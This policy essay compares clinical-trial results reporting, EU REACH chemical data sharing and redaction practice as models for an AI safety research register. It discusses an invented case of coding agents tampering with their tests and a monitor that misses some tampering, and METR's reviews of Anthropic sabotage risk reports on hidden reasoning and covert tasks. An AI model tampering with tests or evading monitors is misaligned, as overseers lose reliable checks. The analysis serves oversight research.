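Because every entry has a completion date, outsiders can work out when the results are due without access to a company's files. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains how a team at the University of Oxford does this automatically. The team's software downloads the register, picks out the trials that seem to fall under the law, and lists each one that is overdue, after allowing 30 days for processing.

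*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research in which some sponsors left finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid disclosing results. This should not work under US law, because the deadline for reporting results runs from the completion date, whatever status is listed, or from the expected completion date if that is all the sponsor has entered.

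### Compliance and enforcement

The first results under the 2017 regulations came due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked the register in September 2019. It excluded 666 trials with permission to delay and found 4,209 that should have reported. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 40.9% of these and, whether on time or late, for 63.8%, which left 1,523 trials with no results. *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007* (DeVito and Goldacre) repeated the check with data from January 2021. In April 2026 the FDA published its own estimate of the share of results still missing. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by the trial-reporting campaign group TranspariMED, compared this estimate with a lower figure from an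 independent tracker.

| Source of the count | Trials due | Results on time | No results submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVito and colleagues, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 36.2% |
| DeVito and Goldacre, January 2021 | 8,863 | 39.5% | 31.2% |
| FDA, 2026 | not given | not given | 29.6% |
| Independent tracker, 2026 | not given | not given | 21.5% |

*Reporting of results for trials that appear to fall under the US law.*

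The two figures for 2026 differ because it is hard to tell from the public record which trials the law covers. One relevant detail, whether a trial is part of an application to the FDA, is commercially confidential, so ClinicalTrials.gov does not publish it. Even the FDA has to examine each trial's files to be sure.

The table probably exaggerates the improvement. The share reported on time did not rise between 2019 and 2021. The share with no results fell, but by 2021 many sponsors had had more time to report late. A missing result is also not necessarily secret, because these counts exclude results published only in a journal.

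DeVito and Goldacre found that sponsors had registered 88.4% of covered trials on time, more than twice the share that reported results on time. Registering a trial takes less work and discloses less than reporting its results. However, the 88.4% figure overstates how well registration works because it excludes trials that were never registered. Finding those trials requires another record, such as a list of funded projects, since a register can reveal missing results only for the trials it lists.

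Commercial secrecy explains only part of the missing results. SmithKline Beecham did conceal results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour, according to the Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*. But in the 2019 data, companies were more likely than universities and other non-commercial sponsors to report on time, and trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, at 31.4%. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, attributes the better record of large companies to their departments for handling regulators. Many universities had nothing similar, and an earlier survey cited in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* found that only 35% of academic organisations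 had a policy on reporting results.

DeVito and colleagues found that overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. This is one sign that companies may withhold results more deliberately than universities, which may miss the deadline simply because they are disorganised. A company with staff to meet the deadline may have chosen not to, though the data do not show the reasons in either case.

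The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay, but only after sending a formal notice and allowing 30 days for a correction. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight recipients of notices since April 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, that October. The notices seem to have worked. When the FDA had sent only five, UAEM, a campaign group that has petitioned the agency to impose fines, called them highly successful in getting sponsors to comply.

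On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent more than 2,200 companies and researchers reminders about missing results from more than 3,000 trials. Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* notes that some reminders seem to have gone to sponsors with valid delays or with results still under review. TranspariMED had suggested the mailing and expects it to bring in hundreds of missing results, since simple reminders from regulators have worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania would prefer fines. Anyone can test whether the reminders work by checking the register to see how many of those trials report results over the next year or two.

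### What an AI safety register would have to record

At least two forum posts propose something similar for AI safety. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* suggests that researchers submit their plans in advance to a venue that welcomes negative and neutral results and, ideally, guarantees publication whatever the outcome. This would help researchers who leave a failed experiment unpublished because they expect no journal or conference to accept it. It would help less with results that a company wants to keep from its rivals.

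*More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* proposes a live database of research questions and the progress on each, and a second database that tracks how many people are working on each proposed way of making AI safer. The post suggests that AI could do most of the collecting and sorting. The databases would then take little effort to keep up to date, but software can gather only what is already public, so if two companies had privately run the same failed test, neither test would appear.

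A register needs some way to make companies list their private work. AI conferences could copy the medical journals and refuse papers on unregistered studies. This would affect researchers who want to publish, but much of the unpublished work at frontier developers seems to be practical research close to the product, which may never have been meant for a conference. A government could adopt the defence department's rule for any research it helps to fund and pass a law to cover the rest, but the trial figures show that a law achieves little at first if nobody enforces it.

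The start date is the most important field, because an entry made after the result is known can't reveal a bias towards successes. The entry also needs an expected end date, so the register can calculate when an outcome is due. The medical deadlines would be too slow, because an AI experiment may take a few days and the model may be obsolete a year after it ends. Registering every experiment would bury readers in trivial entries, so it would make more sense to register only projects above some threshold, such as a month of one person's work. Companies might then split projects to stay below the threshold or combine them to save paperwork.

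Fixed lists would work better than free text for the type of risk, the method and the kind of model, because they would make searching easier and prevent some of the vagueness that GAO found. The register could record effort in broad bands, since a company that would enter $1 for an exact cost may be willing to tick "three to six person-months". The outcome needs at least four options: worked, failed, unclear and abandoned. Without "abandoned", unfinished projects would stay "ongoing" for ever. The contact should be an office rather than a named researcher, because researchers change jobs and, as Hampton's team showed, can forget a study.

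A company could keep some of this information private for a time by filing an entry at the start that only the register's staff can read. The staff could release it when the project ends or after a fixed delay. Until then, they would publish the number of sealed entries and their due dates. ClinicalTrials.gov withholds a detail that helps to decide whether the law covers a trial, which makes it harder for outsiders to check compliance. To avoid a similar problem, an AI register should always show whether a result is overdue, even if it hides the project's subject for a while.

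### One entry at three levels of detail

Suppose a company worries that its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, sometimes tampers with the tests that check its work. A team trains a small model on labelled examples to spot the tampering. After four months, the model catches 92% of the kinds of tampering it saw in training but only 31% of new kinds, and the team gives up. The company could register this project in more or less detail.

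| | Bare | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Monitoring of AI agents. January to April 2026. Finished. | Small model trained on labelled examples to spot coding agents tampering with tests. Failed on unfamiliar kinds of tampering. Three to six person-months. | The middle entry, plus: 4,000 examples from an unreleased agent. Caught 92% of familiar tampering and 31% of new kinds. Mostly missed changes to time limits. |
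| What a rival learns | Almost nothing, since every developer monitors its agents | The company worries about tampering, and one remedy has failed | The company has an unreleased agent, and how much labelled data it used |
| What a colleague elsewhere saves | Up to 60 of 80 working days | Up to 79 of 80 | Up to 80 of 80, and some work on the next attempt |

*An invented register entry. The savings depend on the assumptions below.*

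The savings go to a colleague at another organisation who is about to spend 80 working days on the same idea and would drop it if they knew it had failed. If the register has 40 bare entries under "monitoring of AI agents" and each enquiry takes half a day, the colleague may need 20 days to find the right project, and will succeed only if its owner replies. With middle entries, perhaps two look relevant and checking both takes a day, while full entries make enquiries unnecessary.

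On these assumptions, the middle entry provides nearly all of the saving. The full entry is more useful to someone who wants to improve on the method, because it shows where the small model failed and how many examples the team used. But it also reveals an unannounced product. And the detail about time limits is an information hazard if other companies use similar monitors, because anyone who wants an agent to cheat undetected would learn to start there.

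Listing a project as "failed" carries risks too. A customer or journalist could take it as evidence that the company's agent is unsafe, when the company may have gone on to use a better safeguard. The register could leave out the company's name and have its own staff forward enquiries, but this would offer only modest protection, because there are few frontier developers and a rival may guess which one is working on the problem. A company that finds even this too revealing might still accept an encrypted comparison, which could show that two organisations have similar projects without either seeing the other's entry.

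The middle entry also leaves open whether the method failed because it cannot work or because 4,000 examples were too few. The colleague has to ask, and the company can answer "we would try many more examples" without mentioning the unreleased agent. If the company doesn't reply, the colleague may have to repeat the experiment anyway. DTIC's readers had the same problem when agencies let their requests lapse. A register could discourage organisations from ignoring enquiries by publishing how many each one receives and answers.

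## Compulsory sharing against payment in chemical safety testing

Under EU law, a chemical company must negotiate when a rival asks for its safety tests, and the rival must pay for them. Both duties come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), usually called REACH, which governs the registration and control of chemicals in the EU. Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must normally register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit data on its hazards. An article titled "No data, no market" makes the right to sell the substance depend on this data. More tests become compulsory at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

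Without sharing, ten importers of the same solvent would each have to test it, which would kill ten times as many animals and teach regulators little more. But if nine of them could copy the first importer's results for free, nobody would want to test first. REACH therefore forbids companies to repeat tests on vertebrate animals and makes latecomers contribute to the cost of the original test.

### From inquiry to permission

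A company that wants to register a substance starts by sending ECHA an inquiry. The company identifies itself and the substance, and lists the new studies it would otherwise have to run, separating those on vertebrates from the rest. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* counts 5,131 inquiries that year.

If nobody has registered the substance before, ECHA tells the company so. If somebody registered it less than 12 years ago, ECHA sends the company the earlier registrants' names and addresses, with summaries of the relevant studies, and tells the registrants which company is asking. It also puts companies asking about the same substance in touch with each other.

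The newcomer must then request any vertebrate study it needs. It may request other studies, such as tests on cells, or run its own. Both sides must "make every effort" to agree on terms. Once they do, the owner hands over the agreed information and gives the newcomer permission to refer to the full study. The owner can also ask for the newcomer's registration to wait four more months, which preserves a small head start.

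These talks bring competitors together, so the law limits what they may discuss. The UK kept that limit in its own version of the rules, *Data Sharing and Avoidance of Unnecessary Testing* (2020). Companies may exchange technical data but not production capacities, sales volumes or market shares.

### What the owner still has to sell

The companies that paid for a test can keep the full study report, which is the laboratory's complete account of it. A study summary covers the objectives, methods, results and conclusions, and according to the legal definition on reachonline.eu, it must contain enough information for a reader to judge whether the study is relevant. Registrants include these summaries in their dossiers, and ECHA publishes them online unless it accepts a company's case for confidentiality. A letter of access is a contract that lets a newcomer refer to the data in another company's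 dossier, often without seeing the full report.

A factory worker, a doctor or a competitor can read in a summary that a solvent damages the livers of rats, but the competitor can't use that summary to register the solvent without the study owner's permission. The finding can be public because the owner is selling the right to rely on it. This separates the safety value of a result from much of its commercial value.

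A newcomer may prefer to buy the data rather than access to it. In a 2018 case before ECHA's Board of Appeal, two companies had discussed both a letter of access and a sale of certain data, which the buyer would have submitted separately. They agreed on neither, and the prospective buyer asked ECHA for permission to refer to the animal studies.

The right to payment for a study ends 12 years after its summary is submitted. Under the rules of the European Parliament and Council, other companies may then use the summary for registration without permission. The period runs separately for each study, so a test added in 2020 stays protected until 2032 even if the original registration dates from 2010. The regulation sets no sliding scale for the years in between. A company considering entering the market in year 11 might therefore do better to wait a year, although few would stay out for a decade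 to avoid the payment.

### How companies divide the cost

REACH originally contained little about prices beyond a requirement that companies set them in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way". By 2016 the European Commission had concluded that the sharing rules were falling short of expectations, and that small and medium-sized companies were suffering most. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) now requires agreements to list the cost of each piece of data and the legal requirement it satisfies, with administrative costs listed separately. A company pays only for information that its own registration requires, and data owners can't charge newcomers for the work of establishing that two companies make the same substance.

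Every agreement also needs a method for repaying earlier members when a new member joins. Companies that already had an agreement could waive the itemised list or the repayments if they all agreed, but the waiver does not bind newcomers. Members must keep annual records for at least 12 years after the latest study and show them to each other free of charge. If they cannot agree on a formula, they pay equal shares.

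In an invented case, firm A has paid €120,000 to test a solvent on rats. Firms B and C need the same study and each pay A €40,000, so each of the three has paid a third of the cost. When firm D joins two years later, an equal share falls to €30,000. D pays that amount, which is split equally among A, B and C, so each gets €10,000 back.

| Firm | Cost before D joins | When D joins | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
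| A | €40,000 | Receives €10,000 | €30,000 |
| B | €40,000 | Receives €10,000 | €30,000 |
| C | €40,000 | Receives €10,000 | €30,000 |
| D | Nothing | Pays €30,000 | €30,000 |

*An invented example with equal shares and no administrative costs.*

If A, B and C had also split the cost of a €60,000 study that the law requires only above 100 tonnes a year, D would owe nothing for it while importing 50 tonnes a year. If D's imports later passed 100 tonnes, D would pay €15,000 and the others would each get €5,000 back.

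Payment can solve the free-rider problem in principle. In the earlier example of five companies, depositing a finding cost its owner 3 and gave each of the other four a benefit of 1. If each of the four paid 0.8, the owner would collect 3.2 and make a net gain of 0.2, whatever anyone else did. Each buyer would also gain 0.2.

REACH, however, bases its prices on what a study cost, not on what the owner loses by helping a competitor. Firms A, B and C get €10,000 each from D even if D later takes a million euros of their sales. They may therefore still want to keep D out, so the scheme needs someone who can overrule them.

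### When negotiations fail

The newcomer can take a dispute to ECHA a month after receiving the earlier registrants' names. ECHA's disputes team asks both sides for evidence of their negotiations. If the owner sends none in time, ECHA, under its procedure, decides the dispute using only the newcomer's evidence. ECHA assesses the efforts the parties made to reach an agreement, as it explained in one decision (ECHA, 2021).

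If the newcomer has made every effort and the owner has not, ECHA can permit the newcomer to refer to the study, but the newcomer must first prove that it has paid a share of the cost. An owner who thinks that share is too small can claim a proportionate share, or an equal share if it supplies the full report. It can enforce an equal share in a national court. Companies can also appeal against ECHA's decision. If the newcomer loses, both sides must resume negotiating. Since the newcomer may not repeat the animal tests, an owner can gain by answering slowly.

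Data owners do seem to delay sharing. ECHA lists 15 dispute decisions between February 2022 and January 2024, and 14 of them favoured the newcomer. For seven of the 15, ECHA's keywords include delays or a lack of replies. However, nine of the 14 successful newcomers never received final permission, because they did not prove payment or the dispute ended otherwise. Some may have settled after winning, and others may have given up. At the end of 2020, the UK tried to limit such delay in its own version of the rules by giving owners one month to prove what a study cost and two weeks after payment to supply the agreed information.

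Formal disputes are rare. ECHA's *Report on the Operation of REACH and CLP 2016* (2016) counts 46 up to the end of 2015, fewer than one per hundred joint submissions. Of these, 32 arose in 2010 and 2013, when companies faced registration deadlines. A third of the cases closed without a decision, mostly because the companies reached agreement, and ECHA decided about half of the rest in the newcomer's favour.

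ECHA could not tell whether the low number meant companies were co-operating or were not using the procedure. Some signs suggest they were not using it. Under many agreements, disagreements went to a private arbitrator first, some disputes involved a group of more than 70 companies, and ECHA's helpdesk received almost 1,000 questions about managing the groups before the 2013 deadline.

### How much repetition the scheme prevents

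Most registrations are joint. ECHA's *Registration Statistics* recorded 54,019 registrations, of which 50,500 (93%) were part of joint submissions. The share was 92% in ECHA's *Registration dossiers for the 2013 Deadline*. In the *Registration Statistics*, there were about four members relying on each company that led a joint submission.

By the final deadline for existing substances in 2018, 13,000 companies had submitted 88,300 dossiers covering 21,550 substances, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). ECHA had expected a similar number of dossiers, but covering 30,000 substances.

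These figures are the closest available measure of how often existing data replaced new tests, but they are rough. With four members for each leader, the scheme did not necessarily prevent four sets of tests, because some members would have stopped importing a substance rather than pay for laboratory tests, and some shared studies were themselves new. ECHA judged in 2016 that the rules had been effective in avoiding unnecessary animal tests and reducing the total cost of registration. That is plausible, since the law bans repeat tests on vertebrates, but ECHA also admitted that it lacked complete information on how companies shared data.

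### Complaints about prices and quality

Newcomers in the early disputes complained most often about prices. Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions*, which covers 25 disputes under REACH, mentions unexplained costs, letters that cost the same whatever tonnage the buyer handled, and yearly increases that nobody had justified. From the disputes it received, ECHA calculated that administration made up about 25% of the price of a letter on average, with a range of 5% to 65%. These figures cover only disputed agreements, so the typical letter may have been better value.

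Small companies found the process hardest. They had fewer staff to work on it, and the Commission thought they were more vulnerable to unequal treatment and language barriers. The co-ordinator of one group of fertiliser companies described consultants negotiating with other consultants while the companies hardly spoke. A large company can spread the cost of a REACH department over hundreds of substances, but a company with only two to register has little reason to train someone for the job.

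Sharing data also doesn't improve its quality. In 2015, only 37% of about 4,500 dossiers had hazard information that passed ECHA's automated screening, up from 28% in 2010. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026) reports that between 2021 and 2025 ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information. ECHA looks particularly for dossiers with likely gaps, so these figures don't give the failure rate for all dossiers.

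Companies that leave the joint submission may do worse still. In 2025 ECHA checked 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out, and almost all broke the rules, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* (2026). The sample is small, but the result suggests that some companies opt out to avoid paying for proper data.

The free-rider problem returns after registration, when someone has to keep the dossier up to date. *ECHA publishes five-year REACH and CLP review* (Food Packaging Forum, 2021) notes that co-registrants do not always keep contributing, because they have little incentive to. It also cites a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system for updating dossiers and 18% were breaking the duty to update them. ECHA's announcement of its 2026 review (reproduced in Certifico, 2026) still lists late updates and the availability and quality of data as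 problems.

Compulsory sharing can also spread errors. If four companies rely on one flawed study, all four get the same wrong answer, and the law stops a fifth from repeating the animal test to check it, so regulators have to find the error themselves. Sharing is probably still worthwhile for chemicals, given the animals and money saved, but it would be less so in a young field where teams still disagree about how to run the test.

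### The abandoned revision

The Commission planned a full revision of REACH but never formally proposed one. Its internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version in September 2025. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the proposal would not go ahead. H2 Compliance's *EU REACH Revision* describes one draft that would have made registrations expire after ten years, which might have forced companies to keep their data current.

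Technical changes to the annexes are still possible, but in September 2026 it was unclear which, if any, the Commission would pursue. The sharing rules therefore remain in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025) set up a common data platform for chemicals to make data easier to find and reuse.

### What AI would need to copy the scheme

Companies will pay for a rival's test only if they can use its results to answer the question they have to answer. In chemistry they usually can, because a solvent is the same substance whoever makes it, and laboratories follow standard test methods. These conditions are mostly missing in AI safety research. Two frontier developers' models differ in their training and safeguards, so a test of one provides little evidence about the other, and developers often design their own tests. The nearest equivalent to a shared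 substance is an openly released model that several companies build into their products. Those companies could sensibly split the cost of testing it.

A chemical company also needs the data to sell its product, so it will pay for the right to use a study that anyone can read about. The most serious gap in the comparison is that frontier AI developers in the United States and the EU don't need a licence that depends on a fixed set of safety tests. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, other teams could act on them as soon as they read them, so nobody would have bought a letter of access. Even a licence based on test results would not create a market for every finding, since a regulator might demand evidence that one safeguard works without asking about others that failed.

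AI also has no arbiter that can give one developer the right to use another's results when the two can't agree on terms. A government could create one fairly easily, but it would have few disputes to settle until developers had comparable tests and a legal need for the data. Paying for a dangerous finding also doesn't make it safe to spread. ECHA can put a summary of a toxicity test online, but a developer with a working attack on a released model would have to remove the method before publishing a similar summary.

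## Redaction and restricted release

An organisation with a dangerous or commercially valuable finding can often publish most of its report after cutting the passages that would help an attacker or a rival. If the cuts would leave too little to be useful, it can send the full text to a short list of readers instead. US defence offices combine the two methods when they move sensitive details into an annex that fewer people receive. In AI, the company that did the research usually decides what to cut, and readers have to trust its judgement about passages they can't see.

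### Deciding what to cut

The invented company from the earlier example, whose small model failed to catch a coding agent tampering with its tests, has a full report on the project and wants other developers to learn from it. An editor works through the report passage by passage, asking whom publication could harm, who would do the harm, and whether that person could already find the information elsewhere. If the editor can't name both a plausible victim and a plausible culprit, the editor keeps the passage.

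For the rest, the editor looks for the smallest change that prevents the harm. Replacing a figure with a range, or holding a detail back until a product launch, may be enough.

| Passage in the original | Possible harm | Public version | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and abilities of the unreleased agent | Rivals learn about a coming product | "One of our coding agents", with the name restored at launch | Commercial |
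| 4,000 labelled examples | Rivals learn how much data the company can collect | "Several thousand examples" | Commercial |
| The kind of tampering that the model mostly missed | Someone who wants an agent to cheat undetected learns where to start | "One kind of tampering accounted for most of the misses" | Public safety |
| Caught 92% of familiar tampering and 31% of new kinds | Customers may think the agent is unsafe | Unchanged | None |

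*An invented example of cuts to one report.*

The company may most want to cut the figures in the last row. But those figures are the finding, and the company would struggle to give an honest reason for removing them. Requiring a written reason for every cut discourages cuts like this.

The public version should show where each cut falls, since readers will otherwise assume that the text is complete. The company should keep the original so that somebody can check the cuts later or restore a passage once the reason for removing it no longer applies. Someone who doesn't answer to the report's authors should compare the two versions, reading the public one first, because it is hard to judge how convincing that version is after seeing the evidence it leaves out.

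### Cuts that hide too little or too much

Readers can sometimes work out a redacted result from the figures that remain. Suppose a company tests its model on 200 familiar and 200 new attempts at tampering, then removes the percentage of new attempts caught from the public version of its report. If that version still gives the number caught as 184 of the familiar attempts and 246 of all 400, readers can subtract to find that 62 of the 200 new attempts were caught, or 31%.

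Readers can also infer what was removed by comparing two versions of a report released at different times, or from the length of a gap and the reason given for it. Sometimes the redacted text is still legible. In 2023 Sony blacked out parts of a document with a marker pen for a US court case about Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, and readers of the scan could make out the budgets of two Sony games. An editor can guard against most of this by asking an outsider to reconstruct the missing text from what remains and whatever else is public. Editors and rivals can both now use a language model to do much of that guessing cheaply.

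Redaction can also remove the evidence for a conclusion. If the company publishes only the sentence "small monitoring models do not work on new kinds of tampering", researchers elsewhere can't tell whether the models narrowly missed their target or failed badly. The company could summarise the missing evidence, or weaken the public conclusion until the remaining text supports it. It could also ask an independent reviewer to read everything and vouch for the conclusion, but readers would then have to trust the reviewer.

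Preventing one of these failures can worsen the other. An editor who removes totals so that readers cannot work out the redacted figures by subtraction also removes some of the evidence for the conclusion.

### The redaction clause in California's SB 53

Part of this procedure has been law in California since January 2026, when *California SB 53* (2025) took effect. The act requires companies that build frontier models to publish a report on each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

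According to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, a developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

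The clause does not include the independent check. Each developer decides for itself which redactions are necessary, and nobody outside the company has a routine right to compare the redacted and original versions. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a document that breaks the rules, but would first need some reason to suspect that a redaction was improper. Martinez points out in an article on the law that the permission to redact covers only published documents, so developers cannot use it to redact the incident reports they owe the state.

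A developer can also avoid the duty to explain its redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the document from the start, since there is then no redaction to explain. The main protection against this is the same law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would cover a deceptive omission but not one that is merely unhelpful.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's cuts

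METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has provided the missing check by reviewing several of Anthropic's risk reports. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free access to their models. These reviews cover only Anthropic, whereas a separate METR report covers several developers.

In the first report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the original report, the version with the proposed cuts, and the replacement text, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered how extensive the cuts were, whether the stated reasons were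 right, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether any cut mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report.

The cuts were small and covered details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that the details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. It also confirmed that the public text marked every cut where it occurred, so readers can rely on the unmarked parts being complete.

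METR objected that Anthropic's cuts removed information METR was relying on: evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic kept this information private but, at METR's suggestion, added a description of the kind of evidence it had shared. This is a sensible fix when a cut removes support for a conclusion, although readers still have to take the evidence itself on trust.

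METR's private access also led to a correction that no outside reader could have prompted from the public version alone. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

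METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models, and it managed to interview only one employee to look for inconsistencies. It acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for a newer model in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, making five redactions and explaining each in a footnote. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted all five but found two of the labels imprecise. One passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Another was redacted for "public safety reasons", but the redaction also protected the company's own security. METR thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. None of this changed METR's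 view of the risk, but imprecise labels make it harder for readers to tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

### Missing evidence that nobody redacted

Some of what METR learned about Opus 4.6 came from private correspondence and had never been in the report, so Anthropic had no redaction to mark. For example, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for anything that rewarded seeking power. The public report disclosed that the scan had failed on a small minority of tasks, and METR learned that the figure was 4%. Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in a published test of how well the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This slightly reassured METR, but also made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's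 other experiments.

Undisclosed evidence mattered more in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, because it could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR had no redactions to review, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, which the public could see only in summary.

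According to the summary, none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Five had first given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic had disclosed this elsewhere and explained that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds when asked again. METR learned privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and concluded that an accurate summary would report 15 reassuring answers and one missing answer.

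METR also received the survey questions. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50% that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Employees who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would all have chosen it, so even sixteen such answers would have been weak evidence that the risk was very low. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that the company meant to use it to rule the danger in or out, which may have nudged some of them towards ruling it out.

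METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the published evidence inadequate to establish that conclusion. It agreed mostly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had found the model incapable of such work, and months of public use had produced no credible account of the model automating a dangerous field. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have disclosed more of the material behind the report.

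Anthropic made no cuts to the review, although it could have vetoed publication. METR described the veto as a feature of a pilot and wanted to limit such rights to redaction in future. That would be a substantial improvement, because readers can see that a company has cut a paragraph but may never learn that it has stopped a report.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much the wording of a public version can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

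The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR had concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

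### Publishing a conclusion without most of its evidence

METR published that review alongside its own investigation, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and studied data on unreleased models, training efficiency, computing and staffing. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

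METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it. METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 had been much easier for readers to accept. When a reader asked what had been redacted, Sato, of METR, listed the material and said that none of it had affected the conclusions.

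The redactions did not remove METR's conclusion. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

Readers can check part of the case because the public version includes an analysis of benchmark scores, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On METR's main method, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only these figures might reasonably conclude that the rate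 had less than doubled.

Readers are less able to judge METR's forecast of further progress. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the following year. But it was not confident, because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more information, and the details were redacted by Anthropic. METR did provide a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are but not how strongly the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's concession that the assessment was not transparent about its evidence.

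Anthropic said the cuts removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

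The argument is convincing for details of training methods, because the public as well as Anthropic would lose if publishing them helped every developer to speed up. It is weaker for aggregate results. According to KSL, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, yet a rival would seem to gain little from knowing, for instance, how many of the hidden measures indicated a figure above two. As with other dual-use research, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same cuts for safety alone.

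Much therefore depends on METR's independence. METR disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

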